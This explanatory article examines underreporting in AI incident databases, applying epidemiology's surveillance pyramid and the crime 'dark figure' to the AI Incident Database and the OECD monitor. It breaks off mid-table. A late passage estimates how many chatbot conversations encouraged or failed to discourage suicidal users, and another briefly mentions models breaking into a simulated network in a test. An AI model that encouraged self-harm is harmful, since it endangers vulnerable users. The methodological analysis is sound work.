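# The surveillance pyramid and underreporting in AI incident databases

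## Why recorded cases are only part of what happens

An AI incident database collects records of events in which an AI system caused harm or plausibly could have. Editors build the AI Incident Database mainly from news reports that people submit, the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and sort news stories, and some regulators require companies to report certain events. People often count the entries to judge whether AI is becoming more harmful. Whether a rising count means rising harm depends on how much of the harm is recorded and whether that share stays the same from year to year.

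Epidemiologists and criminologists worked on this problem long before anyone collected AI incidents. Health agencies know of only some infections, and police know of only some crimes. Epidemiologists call this gap the surveillance pyramid, criminologists call it the dark figure, and both have ways of measuring it. Undercounting here means the gap between the harms that occurred and the harms on record, whatever the cause.

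### The surveillance pyramid

The surveillance pyramid represents all cases of a disease, with every infection in the community at the base and the cases known to the national health agency at the tip. The levels in between are the cases known to doctors, hospitals, laboratories and local health departments. Each level contains only a fraction of the cases in the level below.

Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, divide unrecorded cases into two groups. Under-ascertainment covers infected people who never go to a doctor. Some have no symptoms, some expect to recover in a few days, and others stay away because of cost, stigma, distance or their legal status. Underreporting, in the strict sense, covers people who do go to a doctor but whose case never reaches the health agency. The doctor may not order a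 test, the laboratory may not look for the right organism, or the clinic may not report the diagnosis.

In a worked example for one disease, 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms seek care, and 55% of those who seek care are counted in the official figures. These figures therefore include about 30 of every 100 infections (0.90 × 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.297). Dividing 1,000 reports by each share in turn gives the total number of infections they represent.

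| Level | Share of the level below | Cases behind 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the agency | 55% | 1,000 |
| Sought care | 60% | 1,818 |
| Had symptoms | 90% | 3,030 |
| All infections | (base) | 3,367 |

The multiplication factor, here about 3.4, converts the recorded count into the estimated true count. Of the 2,367 missing infections, 818 were in people who saw a doctor, so they count as underreporting. The other 1,549 count as under-ascertainment: 1,212 were in people who felt ill and stayed at home, and 337 were in people who never felt ill.

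The two losses have different remedies. Gibbons and colleagues note that reporting is often more complete where the law requires it. But even if a law got doctors to diagnose and report every patient they saw, it would recover only the 818.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses different terms. It uses "underdiagnosis" when a sick person does not see a doctor, and also when the doctor takes no sample or the test fails. The term therefore includes both under-ascertainment and some underreporting in the sense used above. The CDC reserves "underreporting" for laboratory-confirmed cases that nobody passed on.

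### Multiplication factors in practice

*Food Safety*, a February 2025 report from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, cites a CDC estimate that foodborne *Salmonella* causes 29 illnesses for each case that laboratory testing detects. According to the report, the CDC learns of a case only after a sick person sees a doctor, the doctor sends a sample to a laboratory, the laboratory tests it and finds the organism, and a health department passes the report to the CDC.

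The figure matches the 29.3 that Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues (2011) calculated in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, using data mostly gathered between 2000 and 2008. They relied on telephone-style population surveys that asked people whether they had recently had diarrhea, whether they had sought care and whether they had given a stool sample. They multiplied 41,930 laboratory-confirmed infections a year by 29.3, then removed infections caught abroad or from sources other than food, which left about 1.03 million illnesses.

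In April 2025, *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the 2011 paper of the same title, raised the CDC's factor to about 39. The 2011 calculation used only one marker of severity, bloody diarrhea, to predict who would see a doctor. The new one adds fever, age, sex, race and ethnicity. Scallan Walter and colleagues attribute the higher factor to this change of method, so it is not a sign that doctors had started to miss more cases. They estimate 1.28 million foodborne *Salmonella* illnesses a year, with a 90% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 90% probability, if the model is right) of 866,000 to 1.76 million. The 2011 interval was 645,000 to 1.68 million, so the two mostly overlap.

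The reliability of a multiplication factor depends on the evidence behind it, and *Salmonella* is one of the better-studied cases. For *Clostridium perfringens*, another cause of food poisoning, the CDC had only 811 laboratory-confirmed cases a year, all from outbreaks. It multiplied them by 28.9 to account for cases outside the outbreak reports, and by a further 38.1 for underdiagnosis, a factor it borrowed from *Salmonella* because it had nothing better. This gave an estimate of 889,000 illnesses, with an interval from 19,300 to 3.09 million, a 160-fold range.

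That evidence has to come from outside the record. Gibbons and colleagues describe several sources. In two British studies, researchers followed a sample of the public, asked them every week whether they had had diarrhea or vomiting, and requested stool samples from those who had. Another method uses returning travelers. If Swedish tourists come home from a country with *Salmonella* infections far more often than its official figures would predict, the difference gives an estimate of what that country's system misses. Both methods measure the same harm a second time without relying on doctors' reports in the country concerned.

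### The dark figure and the victim survey

Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for crimes that never enter official records. The idea goes back to the 19th-century Belgian sociologist Adolphe Quetelet. Today researchers measure it mainly through victim surveys, in which interviewers ask a random sample of the public what crimes they have suffered, whether or not anyone told the police.

In the United States, the Bureau of Justice Statistics runs the National Crime Victimization Survey, which in a typical year covers about 240,000 people aged 12 or over in some 150,000 households. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that there were 6.7 million violent victimizations in 2024, of which 47.9% were reported to the police. For property crime the share was 30.5%. The estimated totals are therefore about 2.1 and 3.3 times the reported numbers. People's reasons for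 not reporting include fear of reprisal, not wanting to get the offender into trouble, doubt that the police would help, and a feeling that the matter was private or trivial.

The 47.9% is the latest such share, because the bureau's next release, *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026), gives the number of crimes but not how many the police heard about.

A crime that the victim keeps from the police is an example of under-ascertainment, because the case never reached anyone whose job was to record it. Everyday speech would call it "underreported", but here underreporting means that an officer heard a complaint and did not write it down. The 47.9% does not account for those unrecorded complaints.

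The survey also misses some crimes. It leaves out homicide, since the victim can't be interviewed, and Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, lists the people it does not cover: children under 12, people in prisons and nursing homes, homeless people, and visitors such as tourists. The results also depend on how the questions are worded. In 2024 the bureau gave half of its sample the old questionnaire and half a redesigned one. The old version yielded 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people and the new one 28.7. The old version produced an estimate of about 561,000 rapes and sexual assaults, compared with 911,000 for the new one, while the estimates for robbery were nearly the same. The crime analyst Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, observes that the difference was generally larger for crimes that victims tend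 not to report. The bureau warns against comparing results from the two questionnaires. Anyone who joined the two series would see violent crime rise by almost a quarter even if it had not changed.

Splitting the sample also made the 2024 shares less stable. The share of robberies reported to police rose from 42% in 2023 to 73% in 2024, while the share of rapes and sexual assaults fell from 46% to 24%. Both changes were statistically significant in the bureau's tests, but victims are unlikely to have changed their habits so much in one year, and in opposite directions. For serious violence as a whole, the share rose from around half to over 60%. In *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, Asher thinks the smaller sample is the most likely explanation for that rise. The overall share, which rose from 44.7% to 47.9%, is more reliable.

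### The missing cases are different cases

The chance that a case is recorded depends on how serious it is and who suffers it, so recorded cases differ in kind from unrecorded ones. Multiplying the recorded counts by a single factor would correct for the missing cases only if they were missing at random.

In the 2011 estimates for *Salmonella*, for example, 35% of people with bloody diarrhea sought care, and 36% of those gave a stool sample. For people whose diarrhea was not bloody, the figures were 18% and 19%. So a sample reached a laboratory in roughly 13% of the severe cases and 3% of the milder ones. Hospital patients are even easier to count. In the appendix to the newer *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, 70% of 8,744 patients with a hospital discharge code for gastroenteritis had a sample sent for culture. This is the main reason the CDC's factor for *Salmonella* is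 only 1.5 for hospitalizations and deaths, but about 39 for illnesses.

The laboratory record alone makes *Salmonella* look much rarer and much more dangerous than it is. Between 25% and 29% of laboratory-confirmed patients, depending on the strain, went to hospital. The CDC estimates 12,500 hospitalizations from 1.28 million illnesses, or about 1%. Multiplying recorded deaths by 39, as if that factor applied to every *Salmonella* outcome, would overstate deaths by a factor of 26.

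Property crime follows the same pattern. Owners report 75% of car thefts to the police but only 25% of other thefts, and these shares hardly changed between 2023 and 2024. Car theft makes up about 6% of the property crimes in the survey but about 16% of those reported to the police.

Whether a case is recorded depends on who is affected as well as how serious it is. Gibbons and colleagues point out that migrants and people in remote places may be missing from both the disease record and the population count. Dividing cases by population does not correct for this, because these people are missing from both numbers.

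### How a record grows without more harm

Publicity is one reason the share of cases that gets reported can change. Drug-safety specialists use the term "stimulated reporting" when news about a medicine prompts patients and doctors to report side effects that would otherwise have gone unreported. For infectious diseases, Gibbons and colleagues expect a larger proportion of cases to be recorded in outbreak years, when media coverage and health campaigns lead more people to see a doctor and doctors are more likely to test and report.

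Their example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose there are still 3,367 infections, 90% of them with symptoms, but a month of headlines raises the share who seek care from 60% to 80% and the share reported from 55% to 70%. These two new figures are invented, but neither is extreme. The agency would then receive about 1,700 reports instead of 1,000, a 70% increase with no change in the number of infections.

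Recorded cases can also rise because detection improves. Until about 2013, laboratories found most gut infections by growing the bacteria in a culture. Newer tests look for the organism's genetic material or proteins, and can check one sample for many organisms at once. They greatly improved detection of non-O157 Shiga toxin-producing *E. coli*, a group of strains that laboratories had found hard to diagnose. The 2011 paper lists 1,579 laboratory-confirmed cases a year, and its successor lists 15,648, about ten times as many. Over the same period, the CDC's underdiagnosis factor for these strains fell from 106.8 to 42.7, which means that an infection had become about 2.5 times as likely to be recorded. On the CDC's figures, the rest of the tenfold rise reflects a fourfold rise in estimated infections. That fourfold rise is also doubtful, because the intervals around the two estimates of foodborne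 illness overlap widely, and Scallan Walter and colleagues say that the new tests and methods may have contributed to the higher numbers.

A change in how cases are detected can also hide an improvement. In the July 2026 CDC report *Effect of Diagnostic Test Type on Detection of Salmonella Infections*, Tierney, Louis and colleagues compared 2006–2014 with 2015–2023 at the ten sites where the CDC actively collects laboratory results. Recorded *Salmonella* infections barely changed, from 15.8 to 16.1 per 100,000 people a year. But infections first diagnosed by culture fell from 15.70 to 9.89, while those diagnosed by newer tests rose from 0.17 to 6.23.

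Much of this is replacement, since many patients who once would have had a culture now have the newer test first. Laboratories often culture the organism after a positive result, and infections confirmed by culture, whether as the first test or a follow-up, fell only from 15.70 to 14.30. But the newer tests also detect more mild and isolated infections, which culture used to miss. Tierney and colleagues therefore suggest that prevention may have reduced serious infections while the additional mild ones kept the total from falling. Their data cannot prove this, though a flat total is consistent with it.

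### Three factors behind every count

All these cases fit one identity:

**recorded count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability**

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as meals eaten, miles driven or conversations held with a chatbot. Harm per unit of exposure is the risk of each opportunity. Reporting probability is the chance that a harm that occurs is recorded. It is the reciprocal of the multiplication factor, so a factor of 39 means a reporting probability of about 2.6%. The identity assumes that each entry represents one real harm, so false alarms and duplicates must be removed first. It also works best for one kind of harm at a time, because a single reporting probability for mild and fatal cases together will change whenever the proportion of fatal cases changes.

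For example, suppose all three factors change at once. People use an AI product a million times in the first year and two million times in the second, while the product becomes safer and journalists grow more interested in it.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (uses) | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | doubles |
| Harms per 10,000 uses | 4 | 3 | falls by a quarter |
| Total harms | 400 | 600 | rises by half |
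| Reporting probability | 10% | 20% | doubles |
| Recorded count | 40 | 120 | triples |

Total harm has risen by half, and each use is safer than before. A reader who has only the last row might instead conclude that harm has tripled, or that the product is three times as dangerous. The count would also have risen from 40 to 120 if use and reporting had stayed the same and the product had become three times as dangerous, so a reader cannot tell from the count alone which happened.

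Even when the exposure is known, recorded cases can show the wrong trend. Dividing the entries by the number of uses gives 4 recorded harms per 100,000 uses in the first year and 6 in the second. The product's risk appears to have grown by half, but it actually fell by a quarter.

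## The AI Incident Database compared with mandatory collision reports

The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers harms and near misses, whether alleged or established. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the database's definition of an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system and affects people, property or the environment. One early entry concerns Uber's self-driving test cars running red lights. Most kinds of harm in the AIID have no complete record to compare it with. Self-driving cars are an exception, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions.

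### How a harm becomes an entry

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a public database:

- Detection: someone is able to notice the harm.
- Attribution: someone recognizes that an AI system was at fault.
- Recording: someone makes a record of the harm, and the record survives.
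- Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it, which may not happen if a company has legal reasons to keep quiet.
- Capture: the database picks up the report.
- Scope: the event fits the database's definition of an incident.

Under-ascertainment occurs when nobody notices a harm or nobody connects it with AI. If a company or a reporter knows about the harm but no report reaches the database, that is underreporting.

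The losses at each filter multiply, as they did for *Salmonella*, so differences in the chance of passing compound quickly. Mengesha and colleagues put no numbers on the filters, but as an invented example, if a type of harm had a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, about 53% of cases (0.9⁶) would become entries. With a 50% chance at each filter, fewer than 2% would.

The harms that reach the database easily are sudden, dramatic, new and obviously connected with AI, and their victims speak English and can make themselves heard. Mengesha and colleagues give the examples of a chatbot in the United States whose shocking answer goes viral and forces the company to make a statement, and a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. Cases of algorithmic bias that come out through lawsuits or academic research have a moderate chance of being recorded.

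Slow, diffuse harms to people with little power rarely reach the AI Incident Database. Suppose a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalizes residents of certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to bring a claim, and no journalist writes about it. The lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

### Who finds the incidents

By mid-2026, the AIID contained 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles but also academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of these, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit articles they happen to come across. Some also set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search the foreign press. Editors then decide what qualifies and group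 the reports about each event under one entry.

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analyzed the 962 incidents that the AIID held in March 2025. The 123 contributors had sent an average of 40 reports each, but most had sent only one and a handful had sent hundreds. The most active were current or former editors. Almost all the reports were in English. Seven incidents concerned police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and Richards and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on policing may reflect what a small team of editors chose to submit.

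The AIID grew from 962 incidents in March 2025 to 1,200 in October 2025 and 1,460 by mid-2026, a little over 30 a month. At that pace, the total would be somewhat above 1,600 by December 2026. The pace depends on how much time contributors and editors have and on how many harms reach the news.

Harms reported in the news may still be missing from the AIID. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. Only 47 came from the AIID, compared with 1,143 from the OECD's automated monitor. They removed duplicates, so the split may partly depend on which database they credited when an incident appeared in both.

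### The California test

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the AIID tracks a harm for which a better record exists. Sean McGregor, who started the AIID, is a coauthor. The paper compares the AIID's 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 with the reports that companies file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. A company that tests self-driving cars on California's public roads must report a collision within ten days, and must state each year how many miles its cars drove in autonomous mode. Companies face penalties if they don't comply, so a collision should enter this record whether or not a journalist hears of it.

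In the period both records cover, the AIID had 0 to 4 incidents a month, and the regulator received 0 to 22 collision reports a month. The regulator's file held 793 reports in all.

Abraham and colleagues first tested whether the two counts rise and fall together. They used the correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the two series move in perfect step, and 0 if a high month in one doesn't help predict the other. The coefficient was 0.123. Its square is 0.015, so the collision reports account for about 1.5% of the month-to-month variation in AIID incidents. Because press coverage can lag behind a crash, the researchers also shifted the series against each other by up to six months. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

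They then sorted the months of each series into six phases modeled on epidemics, such as "no evidenced occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". The phases matched in 13 of 85 months, or 15.3%. Some matches would occur by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for them. Given how often each phase appeared in each series, chance alone would produce 9.7% agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

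**kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the AIID gave almost no information about the phase listed in the collision record.

In October 2023, for example, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly none, the sharpest fall in the Cruise data. The AIID did not show this fall. Its average for self-driving incidents was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The difference was not statistically significant, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a burst of press coverage.

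### Incidents per mile

The mileage reports measure exposure, which AI incident data usually lack. From December 2020 to November 2024, test cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the AIID gained 39 self-driving incidents, an average of 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the four years. That would be a large improvement, but the data are also compatible with no change, because if the true rate had stayed constant, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time (p = 0.274).

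Abraham and colleagues take the result to suggest that growth in driving, rather than growth in risk, accounts for the number of incidents. But they divided AIID incidents, not collisions, by miles, so the result still depends on the probability that a collision is reported. Even if the decline is real, it may reflect a drop in the share of collisions that make the news rather than a drop in collisions per mile.

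### Problems with the comparison

The two series cover different events. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the AIID incidents come from several jurisdictions while the miles come only from California. Of the three incidents they rate as most serious, one concerns the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and another concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Neither could appear in a file of self-driving collisions. Teslas may also account for much of the self-driving series, which has 75 incidents. Richards and colleagues counted 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes in the AIID as a whole. Abraham and colleagues exclude Teslas later in the paper because a human driver is supposed to supervise them, but they do not appear to have excluded them from the statistical test.

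The stated period, January 2019 to February 2025, is 74 months, but the paper gives 85. The published percentages only work with 85 months (13 of 85 is 15.3%, and no whole number of months out of 74 gives that figure), so the calculation must include 11 months outside the stated dates. The paper also gives the range of collisions as 0 to 22 a month while saying that every month had at least one.

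Kappa has a further weakness here, because its low value largely reflects how few incidents the AIID contains. The AIID had no incident in 46 of the 85 months, so those months fell into the phase "no evidenced occurrence". The collision series never entered that phase, so more than half of the months could not have matched. The phases also depend on the cut-offs. Raising one cut-off to half a standard deviation moved 26 of the 128 months in the full AIID series to a different phase.

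A fairer test would limit both series to driverless cars in California and the same months. Agreement might not improve, because removing the other incidents would make an already sparse series sparser. The exact values of 0.123 and 0.062 deserve little weight. The large gap in numbers and the missing Cruise suspension are better reasons to doubt that the AIID can track collisions.

### What experts can recover from the same entries

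Abraham and colleagues argue that the AIID is still useful because people who know the industry can read its entries and work out what the statistics miss. To show this, they excluded the collision reports, incidents involving Teslas and incidents outside California, then read the remaining entries.

Abraham and colleagues report three turning points. Waymo's first incident, in February 2016, marked the start of self-driving risk in California. A Cruise collision in June 2022 showed that a second large operator had entered the market, and the pedestrian accident in October 2023 marked Cruise's departure. In the conference abstract, they say that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

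An algorithm that looks for lasting shifts in the average found five in the collision reports, including one in December 2021 and one in August 2023. The experts dated Cruise's arrival six months after the first of these two shifts and its departure two months after the second. The same algorithm found shifts in February 2021, October 2022 and November 2024 when run on the AIID series alone. None of these corresponds to Cruise's departure, so the experts did better than the algorithm on that point.

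Abraham and colleagues carried out this demonstration themselves, knowing the industry's history and with the collision data in the same paper. A reading by an independent panel that had never seen the regulator's figures would be a stronger test. The method also assumes that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that the number of incidents depends mainly on the number of miles driven. That may be reasonable for robotaxis, but safety monitoring is meant to detect whether the cars are becoming more dangerous. They accept that their reading identifies changes in deployment and not changes in underlying risk.

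### Removing media attention from deepfake counts

No regulator keeps a file of deepfake incidents, and there is no equivalent of mileage to measure exposure. Abraham and colleagues therefore used substitutes when they analyzed 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID from March 2017 to September 2025. To estimate exposure, they counted stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects they like or want to find again. They added up the stars of eight deepfake tools and halved each star's weight every two years. To measure attention, they used Google Trends data on how often people search for "deepfake".

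A regression then predicted the number of incidents each month from the stars, the searches and a time trend. The unexplained part counted as excess risk. This excess jumped in March 2022 and stayed above its earlier level for 43 months, although the raw count did not surge until 2023.

Abraham and colleagues link the jump to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but the timing does not fit. In their appendix, they describe Roop as the tool that "triggered the 2023 viral explosion", which came at least nine months after the jump. The date of the main jump is also unstable, ranging from September 2021 to January 2023 under their alternative settings. When they divided the series more finely, the excess was back near its long-run average from February 2025, even though the AIID was then gaining 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period.

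The substitutes are weak. A star shows that someone took an interest in a tool, but is little guide to how many fakes people made with it. People may search for "deepfake" because of excited press coverage or because deepfakes are hurting more people, so a model that removes the effect of searches could also remove some of the rise in harm. The estimated effect of searches was large, at 88% more incidents per standard deviation, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.121). Abraham and colleagues concede that no adjustment can fully separate a rise in harm from contributors' greater vigilance during a wave of publicity.

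### How a blog post became a "study"

In early 2026 the AIID's blog published a roundup of recent incidents in which Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, wrote that deepfake-enabled fraud "is now a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

Abraham and colleagues take this story as a sign of how much the public wants such verdicts, and of the responsibility of whoever issues them. A roundup of news stories can only establish that journalists reported many cases of deepfake fraud. The fraud may well be industrial in scale, but estimating that scale would require a victim survey. The article could also lead to stimulated reporting in the AIID.

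### When routine harms stop being news

Publicity raises the AIID's incident count, but familiarity may lower it, because a chatbot inventing a legal case is no longer news once it has happened many times. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI systems, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect these effects to partly cancel out, but suspect that the growing loss of routine cases "heavily dominates". This is a judgment rather than a measurement, and not every author endorses every claim in the report.

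If Trout and colleagues are right, one of their own findings is weaker. They compared incidents involving generative or frontier AI with business spending on access to AI models. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled while spending grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell to 8.7% of their starting level. They found similar declines with other measures and took them as a sign that AI was becoming more reliable per use. But incidents per dollar would have fallen just as much if AI had remained equally harmful per dollar and each harm had become about 11 times less likely to enter the AIID. Reduced reporting seems unlikely to explain the whole decline, but it could explain part of it, and Trout and colleagues don't estimate how far reporting has fallen.

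How editors handle repeated harms can also keep the count down. One AIID entry covers a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Paeth and colleagues explain that news reports often group such crashes without the details needed to tell them apart. The AIID has also proposed a category called "variants" for failures that a widely used system repeats with many people. It would attach similar cases to a known incident, which makes sense for a catalogue, but the number of incidents would then stop rising while the harm continued.

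A new type of harm may attract intense news coverage at first and very little once it is common, so its count in the database could rise quickly and then level off while the harm itself grew steadily. Researchers could check this for self-driving cars by using California's collision records to measure what share of each year's reported collisions reached the news.

### What the founders meant it for

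According to Paeth and colleagues, the AIID's goal is to make similar incidents less likely to happen again. Its founders did not set out to measure rates. They modeled it partly on the public list of known software vulnerabilities that security specialists use, and also took inspiration from aviation's accident databases. An engineer who wants to avoid a known failure may need only one well-documented case. Another 50 reports of the same failure add little, so missing most repeat cases is not a serious fault for that purpose.

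Richards and colleagues doubt that the AIID achieves this goal either. News stories seldom explain what went wrong inside a system, and the AIID, unlike aviation, has no investigators of its own. Its editors have tried to get explanations from the companies involved. Of the 163 reports they had tagged as responses, only five were official statements from a developer or operator, and none contained enough technical detail for others to learn from.

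Richards and colleagues see more value in the AIID as a record of how people react to AI harms. In one case, students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. The AIID entry on this case contains 21 reports tagged as responses, which describe the reactions of parents, the school, the police and lawmakers.

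## The OECD monitor and the harms that news does not record

The AIID can grow only as fast as its contributors and editors work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, avoids that limit by automating its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). In early December 2026, AIM held about 19,500 entries, roughly 12 times as many as the AIID. It finds far more news stories, but it can't find a harm that no journalist reported, and many of its entries describe no harm.

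### From news story to entry

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system led to harm, and an AI hazard as one in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm. Harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. When Mengesha and colleagues consulted AIM earlier in 2026, it held 14,530 entries, of which 9,218 were incidents and 5,312, more than a third, were hazards.

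According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a company called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor then takes only events with an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition", which leaves about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards the events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.

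The models assign these labels from a summary of each event, so they then classify the individual articles as well, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an incident with three articles is reclassified as a hazard if two of them describe a hazard. Another model writes a title and summary. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model judges whether any of them covers the same event. If none does, AIM adds a new entry.

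AIM collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues point out that coverage of an incident can continue for months or years, as first reports give way to analysis and trend stories. A death, a lawsuit six months later and a settlement the following year could become three entries.

The OECD adopted this method in November 2024, replacing the older machine-learning techniques that AIM had used. It is relabeling the earlier entries, but until it finishes, anyone comparing 2023 with 2025 is partly comparing two classifiers, much as anyone comparing the *E. coli* figures was partly comparing two kinds of laboratory test.

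### Entries without harm and harms entered twice

AIM's list had 17 entries dated December 1, 2026, and six of them were hazards. Five were warnings or risk assessments. A former OpenAI researcher warned of a collapse in asset prices, the Danish central bank and a British regulator warned of threats to finance, the Bangladesh army warned of fake posts, and the credit-rating agency Fitch tested how companies would cope if AI disrupted their business. The sixth was a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to launch an AI data center into orbit by 2027. The software's explanation mentioned space debris, overheating and financial risk.

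Most of these entries fit the OECD's broad definition of a hazard, so they aren't all errors. In November, the OECD even listed Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-center components as a hazard. But AIM's total includes forecasts, warnings and business plans, so it is not a count of harms alone.

Some entries are plain mistakes. In June 2026, the OECD listed as an incident a retinal implant that had restored partial sight to a blind patient. The software's explanation described this as "injury or harm to health in a positive sense". By September, AIM's explanations mentioned a separate category for beneficial uses, which should keep such stories out.

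AIM also enters some events twice. On December 1, a breach of Canadian government networks had its own entry and shared another with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. In October, the OECD listed the discovery of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, once as a hazard and once as an incident. In June, a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash appeared twice. The software failed to match the two entries in each pair, even though they were at most a day apart and so fell within the four-day window.

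Other entries combine many harms. A single entry from September covers 12 deepfake pornography sites with about 1,200 victims. Another, added in November, covers an Italian fine against Meta over a feature that affected about 20 million users. The OECD also dates entries by the news, which may come long after the harm. For example, it listed a lawsuit over a July attack by OpenAI's models under September 29.

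### Incidents as a share of AI news

According to AIM's website, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". The share is the number of incidents and hazards divided by the number of AI-related news events. It has an advantage over the raw count, because if newspapers doubled their coverage of everything to do with AI, the numerator and denominator would both double and the share would stay the same.

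Suppose AIM finds 3,000 incidents among 100,000 AI news events in one year and 5,000 among 200,000 in the next. The count has risen by two-thirds, while the share has fallen from 3% to 2.5%. If journalists had become twice as likely to report any given AI event, harm would have fallen by a sixth. But if the extra news was about new products and share sales, and journalists were no more likely to report a harm than before, harm would have risen by two-thirds.

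Neither calculation gives the harm per use, because the share is a percentage of news stories, not of conversations, miles or decisions. It would be 2.5% whether use had stayed the same or grown tenfold.

The same caution applies to comparisons between kinds of harm. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. It finds that the share of coverage is growing for some themes and shrinking for others, while for the rest it rises and falls. A theme's share depends on how much coverage the other themes get, so it can shrink even when the theme gets more coverage. If privacy stories rose from 20 out of 100 to 40 out of 400, their share would halve while their number doubled.

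### Did the count jump in September 2026?

Public concern about AI surged in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development and a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned of AI's dangers. If publicity drives AIM's count, the count should have grown faster then. AIM's website shows a running total, so comparing totals from different dates gives the rate of growth.

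| Period in 2026 | New entries | Entries per day |
|---|---|---|
| June 6 to September 14 | 1,987 | 20 |
| September 14 to September 29 | 362 | 24 |
| September 29 to October 22 | 588 | 26 |
| October 22 to November 10 | 356 | 19 |
| November 10 to November 27 | 503 | 30 |
| November 27 to December 5 | 222 | 28 |

Growth picked up by about a fifth after mid-September, but it fell back in late October and was fastest in the second half of November, when the OECD's total passed 19,400. That initial rise of four entries a day is no larger than the later swings. The test is also weak because the summer figure includes the first two weeks of September, and an error of one day in the dates would change the late-September rate by about 1.6 entries a day. The new category for beneficial uses may also have removed some entries that AIM would have accepted in June.

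The entries show the effect of the publicity more clearly. Of the 17 newest entries on September 14, the OECD had labeled eight as hazards, and seven of those eight recorded someone warning about AI or calling for a slowdown. The call by the heads of the AI companies appeared twice. Here the publicity itself became an entry, whereas in stimulated reporting, publicity brings real but unreported cases to light.

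### How many conversations about suicide go wrong?

Conversations with chatbots about suicide are private, and news outlets cover them mainly when someone dies or a family sues. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm, in 2024 and in 2025, in which a chatbot encouraged a US user or failed to discourage them.

The researchers began with the databases. AIM had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but most concerned the same few cases and lawsuits or described chatbots' behavior in general. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one harm remained for 2024 and four for 2025. The AIID had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated how many harms each AIID entry represented, and the totals were 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from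 two entries, one of them about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

Mengesha and colleagues then made an estimate that did not rely on news reports. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to the number of weekly US users of all chatbots, which they estimated from ChatGPT's user figures and its share of web traffic. Their estimate of weekly users rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

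They used OpenAI's test results for successive models to estimate the share of conversations that went wrong: 60% until July 2025, 20% for August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
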